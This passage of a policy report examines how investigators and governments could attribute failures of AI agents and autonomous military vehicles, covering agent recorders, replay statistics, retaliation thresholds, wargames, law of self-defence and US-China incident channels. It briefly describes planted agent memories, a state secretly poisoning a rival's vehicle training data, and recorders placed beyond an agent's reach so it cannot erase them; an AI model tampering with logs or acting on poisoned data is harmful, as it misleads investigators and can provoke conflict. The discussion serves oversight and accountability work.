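General-purpose models come under separate rules. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 55 still requires developers of the most capable ones to document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". That duty has applied since August 2025 and is the one most likely to cover companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether it covers their 2026 incidents is debatable, because the Act excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in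 real-world conditions.

Standards could supply the missing detail, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the others. Their programme includes an international draft on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Agent protocols don't supply the detail either. Sardianos and colleagues report that MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, has no audit function, and that A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, offers only an identifier for matching related messages.

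### Recorders on aircraft and crewless ships

American aviation rules require airliners built since August 2002 to record 88 listed measurements, from airspeed to the position of the controls. Regulators can write such a list because every airliner has wings, engines and a rudder. AI agents differ more from each other, but they all have inputs, memory, tools and permissions, so a short compulsory list seems feasible.

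Aviation rules also came to require longer recordings as investigators found gaps. In January 2024 a panel blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282. The aircraft landed safely, but nobody stopped its cockpit voice recorder, which kept only the last two hours and overwrote the emergency. Later that year the US Congress required recorders that keep 25 hours. Six months of records may likewise be too short for AI agents, because a planted memory can go unused for longer than that before it does harm.

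If the crew can switch off a recorder, investigators have to work out why it stopped. In 1997 both recorders on SilkAir flight 185 stopped minutes before it dived into a river in Sumatra, killing all 104 people aboard. American investigators concluded that the captain had probably crashed it on purpose, while the Indonesian authorities said that the evidence could not establish a cause. HANSARD's serial numbers would reveal such a gap, but not who made it. Its recorders are kept out of the agent's reach so that there are far fewer suspects when a gap appears.

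The rules for voyage data recorders are designed for ships with a crew. On a crewless ship, the recorder's bridge microphones would pick up nothing useful, because decisions would be made in the steering software or in a control room on land. Cargo ships need a recorder only if they are at least 3,000 gross tonnage and sail internationally, so most uncrewed survey craft need none. In 2025 the International Maritime Organization planned a voluntary code for autonomous ships for 2026 and a mandatory one to take effect in 2032. A code that only extended the current recorder rules would miss the software's inputs and the instructions from shore.

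### Objections to keeping so much

**Privacy.** The memory of a financial or medical agent contains other people's private information, so a complete copy is a target for thieves. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping the hashes for years and the contents for a shorter time, with disclosure only under legal process. This protects people, but a hash can only confirm that a surviving document is genuine, so it can't help investigators explain a failure once everyone has deleted the contents. Aviation instead limits the use of cockpit recordings, which are also sensitive. International rules generally bar their use for anything other than the safety investigation unless a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm.

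Developers can prove that a log is authentic without publishing the model behind it, which Sardianos and colleagues say partly answers the objection about trade secrets. The AI Act also requires authorities to keep what developers submit confidential. Neither measure helps a victim or defendant who needs to examine the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that no standard procedure exists for getting evidence from a developer, so most outsiders depend on the developer's goodwill.

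Military secrecy is a harder problem, and neither proposal covers it. It probably kept the United States from publishing the Sentinel drone's flight data. A military could publish only hashes of its records at fixed intervals and show the records themselves to a trusted third country later. That would prove that nobody had rewritten the records after the incident, but not that they were true when the military made them, because a state that expected to need a cover story could write a false log in advance.

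An agent's records take up relatively little space if engineers avoid storing the same text repeatedly. If an agent takes 500 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, or roughly 8 kilobytes, storing only the new text takes about 4 megabytes. Storing everything the model read at every step takes about a gigabyte, because the early text is saved 500 times. For a million such runs, the totals are 4 terabytes, which fit on a single hard drive, and 1,000 terabytes. Large developers already keep text on this scale, as Anthropic's second search of its transcripts showed. Running the recorders and the replays would probably cost more than storing the text, and Sardianos and colleagues give no estimate for either.

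**Inexact replay.** A model makes random choices as it writes, so the same inputs can lead to different actions. HANSARD would save the random seed, the settings, the model version and every tool result, and would repeat the replay many times where an exact copy is impossible. In the repair ship case, 20 runs with the notes and 20 without were enough to show a difference. The old model cancelled 18 times with the notes and once without them, a drop of 85 percentage points, or at least about 69 points after allowing for the margin of error.

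Rare behavior is much harder to reproduce. If an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 runs, there is a 98% chance that it will not appear in 20 replays, and an investigator would need about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the developer has changed the model without keeping the old version, no number of replays can make up for the loss. Sardianos and colleagues say that investigators should make no causal claim in that case.

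## What governments can do before the cause is known

Good records can shorten an inquiry, but seldom to the few days a government has to decide how to respond. American investigators took almost 20 months to publish why the *Dali* lost power. Politicians accused Russia, and then "the Anglo-Saxons", within days of the Nord Stream blasts. A government that has lost a ship, a cable or a drone has to choose its first response when it can only estimate how likely each cause is.

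### Two ways to be wrong

A government that acts early may retaliate for an accident, and the other side, knowing it attacked nobody, will see the retaliation as the first attack. If the government waits, it may let an attack go unanswered, which leaves the victim with the damage and shows the attacker that the method works.

How sure a government should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let R be the harm from retaliating for an accident, E the harm from excusing an attack, and p the probability that it was an attack. Acting is the better choice when p × E is greater than (1 − p) × R, which means when

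p > R / (R + E)

If an air strike in answer to an accident does nine times as much harm as leaving an attack unanswered (an invented ratio), the government should be 90% sure of sabotage before it strikes. Sending escorts with the next survey vehicle requires less certainty. Unneeded escorts do little harm, but going without them might mean losing another vehicle, so if the ratio is reversed, 10% is enough. On the first morning after the invented survey vehicle fell silent, the probability of sabotage was about 53%, which justifies escorts but not a strike. When evidence from the log later lowered it to 6%, the government could have called the escorts home.

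An attacker who can guess the threshold will choose a method that leaves the victim with too little evidence to meet it. Suppose an attacker gains 10 by cutting a cable and loses 100 if the sabotage is proven. If investigators can prove half of such attacks, the expected loss is 50, which is more than the gain. If they can prove only 5%, the expected loss falls to 5, and the attacker comes out ahead on average.

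Repeated sabotage is harder to hide than a single act. If a strait averages two cable breaks a year from unrelated accidents, the chance of eight or more in one year is about one in 900, so a cluster that large would suggest a common cause even if nobody could prove what caused any single break. That cause could be innocent, such as a growing fleet of badly maintained tankers. But a coastal state can inspect anchors, add patrols and keep a repair ship nearby before it knows whether the cause is innocent, because these measures work against both careless crews and saboteurs.

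### What officers did when they lost a machine

Whether a government can wait depends partly on how strongly its own people want to retaliate. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested how much that desire changes when nobody is aboard the aircraft. He recruited 28 people with military experience, about half of whom had worked in air defence or drone operations, and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

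In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia was backing attacks on Dakastan, a fictional American ally. Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan with a missile, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read an otherwise identical scenario in which it was a crewed plane and its crew of four had died.

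All three teams with a dead crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four drone teams did. Seven teams is a tiny sample, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be the three with dead crews is 1 in 35.

The discussions help to explain the result. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But they feared that ignoring the loss would invite another, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts, a higher alert level and flights to show strength. A government can make these kinds of response at 53%, and they leave time for an inquiry.

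Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers on a similar scenario, with five possible responses from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they chose milder responses for a drone than for a crewed aircraft, even when rescuers had saved the pilot.

These results are of limited use to anyone who has to respond before the cause is known, because every player knew that a missile had brought the aircraft down and who had fired it. The games measured the pressure to retaliate for a known attack. To learn how officials handle doubt, a researcher could present every team with the loss of the same drone and vary only what they are told about the cause. Some teams would be told that a missile was confirmed, some that the drone went silent for unknown reasons, and some that the rival says it caused a fault by accident.

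In these games, the harm was done to the machine. If a malfunctioning machine killed people instead, the restraint would probably disappear, since deaths were what separated the two groups. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* describes a 2020 RAND wargame that came closer to that situation. Its players could set their systems to different levels of autonomy, and the speed of the machines led to escalation that the players had not intended. But it was one game without a comparison group, so it shows only that such escalation can happen.

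Wargames can show which responses are plausible and why people choose them, but not how often a real crisis would go the same way. Lin-Greenberg's players were American, had no live opponent, and were advising a commander, whereas elected leaders usually make the final decision about using force.

Restraint may also encourage more incidents. Lin-Greenberg reports another wargame in which players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected no retaliation. Real governments seem to treat drones similarly. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* points out that NATO forces shot at the Russian drones that entered Poland in September 2025 but only intercepted three Russian fighters that entered Estonian airspace that month.

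### Whether a malfunction can be an armed attack

Suppose state A deploys a fleet of armed underwater vehicles programmed to fire if A comes under attack. A has put them through its normal tests. Two warships from state B pass lawfully through A's coastal waters. The vehicles mistake this for an imminent attack and sink both ships.

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The vehicles are part of A's armed forces, so A is responsible for what they do. On a strict reading of the Charter, A broke the law, because nobody was attacking it. On a more lenient reading, an honest and reasonable mistake is an excuse. The United States made a similar argument after it shot down Iran Air flight 655, and several other governments, including Britain and France, seemed to agree. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts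 the excuse for decisions that leave no time to deliberate.

That reasoning fits A's vehicles badly because, although the software had no time, A's engineers and admirals made the important decisions months earlier, when they chose the training data, ran the tests and sent the fleet to sea. A court might therefore ask whether a careful state would have hired hackers to attack the system before deploying it, or tested it against other autonomous vehicles. There is very little state practice to show what states accept as careful enough.

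B also has to decide whether it may legally hit back. Lawyers disagree about whether an armed attack has to be intended. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has hinted that intent matters. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the judges said they knew too little about the circumstances and possible motives of some border raids to call them armed attacks. But the UN Charter doesn't mention intent, and B's admirals can't tell from two sunken ships whether A intended to sink them.

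Necessity may matter more than the definition. A state may use force in self-defence only as far as it needs to. If B believes that the vehicles malfunctioned, it may have nothing left to defend against, unless the rest of the fleet is still at sea with the same fault. If it is, B could make a good case for sinking the vehicles, but not for bombing A's ports. A can remove the reason for sinking them by recalling the fleet, if it can still reach it. It may not be able to, because navies often want autonomous vehicles that can work without a link to shore.

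An attacker can use this uncertainty to set two other states against each other. In a variant of the scenario, B secretly corrupts the training data for A's vehicles. The vehicles then fire on a cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers and on a naval headquarters, both belonging to a third state, C. C can see only that A's missiles hit it. Unless A quickly gives C evidence of the tampering, C will probably blame A, and B may cause a war between its neighbours without using its own weapons.

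### How much proof a state needs

In April 1988 the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. It later showed the International Court of Justice that other mines in the area carried serial numbers matching those of Iranian mines. In 2003 the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and held that the United States had not proved its claim of self-defence.

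A government that must decide in days can't wait 15 years for a court to rule. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, would judge the government's decision by the information it had at the time. That standard is hard to reconcile with a court's, because a leader who reasonably believes the evidence may act on it, and judges may later find the same evidence too thin.

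Milder responses require less proof. A state may take countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty duty it owes the other side, but the UN's International Law Commission warns that it bears the risk of being wrong. Unfriendly acts that break no rule need no proof, so Estonia could expel a Russian diplomat after the fighters entered its airspace. Like the arithmetic, the law broadly favours steps that governments can reverse. It also rules out force in many of the cases that investigators have struggled with, because the court reserves "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, and a cut data cable would rarely qualify.

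### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with crewed ships, because neither government could easily tell a captain's bad judgement from an order. Their navies shadowed each other closely in the 1960s, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

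Commanders could still shadow the other side's ships but had to stay well clear of them. They could no longer rehearse attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at those ships, and pilots could not drop objects near them. The two navies gave advance notice of dangerous exercises. After a collision or other damage, each sent information to the other through naval attachés. Officers from both navies met every year to review what had happened.

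The rules made conduct easier to interpret. Before 1972, a gun pointed at a passing ship might have meant a drill, a bored crew or a threat. Once every captain knew that aiming was forbidden, an aimed gun became better evidence of intent. The annual review also let officers raise complaints with people who understood ship handling, away from the press.

*AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, describes the agreement as a success, and many people share that view. Its effect is hard to judge because relations between the two countries were also improving in the early 1970s. Later agreements on the same model have done less. The United States and China signed one in 1998 and another in 2014, but their ships and aircraft have continued to have dangerous encounters.

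Another gap in the 1972 text is that it defines aircraft as "manned" military craft, so the American drone that a Russian fighter struck over the Black Sea in 2023 was not an aircraft under its terms.

### Rules for machines that meet

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement." States would agree on how their autonomous craft should behave near each other, tell one another about deployments in disputed areas, and set up a way for their militaries to consult, possibly including a hotline.

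Underwater vehicles from two states could fight even if nobody ordered an attack and every vehicle worked as designed. Suppose the engineers of each fleet never expected it to meet the other. State A's vehicles approach state B's and study them with active sonar, which sends out sound. B's vehicles are programmed to jam the sonar. A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. B's vehicles return fire at anything that shoots towards them, and sink A's. An investigator with only A's log might think the sinking was unprovoked. A rule that jamming alone never justifies a shot would have stopped the sequence.

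The proposed rules on vehicle behavior would be easier to check than limits on the weapons themselves, because anyone nearby can observe whether a vehicle kept its distance or fired first, while a rival's software is hidden. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that a state could simply announce how its vehicles will behave. If every state declared that its vehicles would fire only when fired upon, and the declarations were true, no vehicle would start a fight.

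The last condition, to fire only in self-defence, is weaker than it sounds because it depends on the machine's judgement of who shot first. The vehicles that sank two passing warships were also supposed to fire only in self-defence, but they misread what was happening.

States may also break the rules when they benefit from doing so. Before the First World War, a warship was expected to stop a merchant ship and look after its crew before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this could easily be sunk itself, so submarines stopped following the rule. Horowitz and Scharre raise the same worry about marking craft to show how autonomous they are, since a navy might gain by mislabelling them.

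The idea has had some support. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, called in 2020 for measures on military AI modelled partly on the 1972 agreement. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes an expert workshop and a $100,000 grant to study the idea's feasibility. One participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before, which suggests that little work had been done on the proposal. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that governments should negotiate while the form of future military AI is still unsettled, but rules are harder to write for machines that nobody has built.

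### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, American and Chinese officials held their first talks of Donald Trump's second term devoted only to AI. Chen (2026) reported the plan beforehand in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. On 24 September, while Xi Jinping was in Washington, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the meeting had just finished. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

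*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both published versions. They are short and nearly identical, except that the White House uses "SI", for "super intelligence", its preferred name for AI. Neither version defines an incident. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". A drifting armed vehicle could fall under either arrangement, so officials would need to decide in advance which channel to use.

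In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way to send rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that each side should be able to warn the other about its own models, but that neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

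A line for warnings would not have been enough in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to warn about. The victim needed a way to ask, "Are these yours?", and a developer would have had to search its records before its government could answer. Neither government has published a procedure for this.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

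If both sides keep their promise that humans will always decide whether to strike, it could change how each interprets a strike. A government that has made this promise can't easily blame a machine without admitting that it broke its word. An honest government might be embarrassed and delay the admission, but a rival would have more reason to believe an excuse that makes the government look bad.

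The people at each end of a line between governments matter as much as the line itself. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a 2024 Geneva meeting to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a Beijing think tank, say China has not yet set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, though they see the Hugging Face incident as a reason to keep talking.

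A hotline is also useless if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China said it was a civilian craft blown off course by wind, and American officials said it was there to spy. After an American fighter shot it down, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.

### What a government could hand over

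A government that wants to prove that a failure was an accident may have to reveal secret evidence. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), writing about limits on military AI, note that in arms control generally, the openness that reassures a rival can also show it where to strike. AI makes this worse because a rival with a copy of a weapon's model could search for inputs that fool the weapon, whereas a ship's log reveals where the ship has been.

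| What the state could hand over | What it could help to show | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| The type, position and last contact of the vehicle, within hours | The owner is treating the event as a fault | Where the vehicle was patrolling |
| Fault codes and steering orders from the final hour | The vehicle departed from its orders, or followed them | Some details of the software |
| Sensor recordings and the model | Why the software identified a threat | What the sensors detect and how to deceive them |
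| The full record, to a neutral expert who reports only a conclusion | The record supports the owner's account | Little, if the expert is discreet |

The owner could have written any of these records to fit its story, and publishing their hashes beforehand would not rule that out.

A state's actions may persuade a rival more than its statements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B thinks there is a 60% chance that A sank its ships on purpose. A says that its vehicles malfunctioned. If that claim has the same likelihood ratio of 1.5 as the rival laboratory's explanation in the Hugging Face example, the probability falls only to 50%. Then A brings its whole fleet to the surface, where B's satellites can count the vehicles, and takes them home for retesting. If 50% of innocent states would do this but only 5% of guilty ones would, the probability falls to about 9%. The recall is persuasive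 because A gives up a weapon that an attacker would want to keep. If guilty states learned that a recall reliably led to forgiveness, more of them would do it, and it would become less persuasive.

A message that an armed vehicle has stopped responding is far more convincing an hour before it hits something than an hour after, because an attacker who sent an early warning would give up surprise. Sending such warnings is probably the best use for an incident channel. Late gestures can fail even when they are expensive. In 1996, eight years after shooting down Iran Air flight 655, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, and Iranian leaders still call the shooting deliberate.

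### Why governments may prefer doubt

All of these proposals assume that governments want to know the cause and want others to know it, but often they don't. Publicly confirming an attack puts a government under pressure to respond, which it can avoid by calling the cause unclear.

Russia's behaviour in 2015 seems to support the sceptics. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) notes that the United States also tends not to publicise drone losses, and that when Iran reportedly tried to shoot one down in 2012, the United States responded with diplomatic notes and fighter escorts. Poland has classified most of its findings about the drones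 of 2025.

These cases are weaker evidence than they seem that governments prefer uncertainty about the cause. Everyone knew that Turkey had shot down the Russian drone, and Russia could still ignore the loss because it was minor, as Lin-Greenberg's players would have predicted.

Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) examines a better example, from the Korean War. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea. American officials knew but said nothing, because public anger might have forced them into a wider war. But officials on both sides knew the truth and were hiding it from the public.

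The Korean example is a reason to prefer a private exchange, like the one the navies set up in 1972, over a body that would publish its findings during a crisis. Two governments could then agree on the cause while telling their voters very little. The drawback is that the public couldn't check whether its leaders had excused an attack for a bad reason.

Doubt about the cause also protects whoever is doing the damage. An article on Lawfare, a website about national security law, argues that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planning, and easier still when there are no agreed rules to accuse anyone of breaking. A government may welcome an unclear cause once, but if it leaves a series of such losses unanswered, its rival has reason to try again. Iran's forces kept harassing American drones after 2012, and in June 2019 they shot down a Navy drone worth $130 million.
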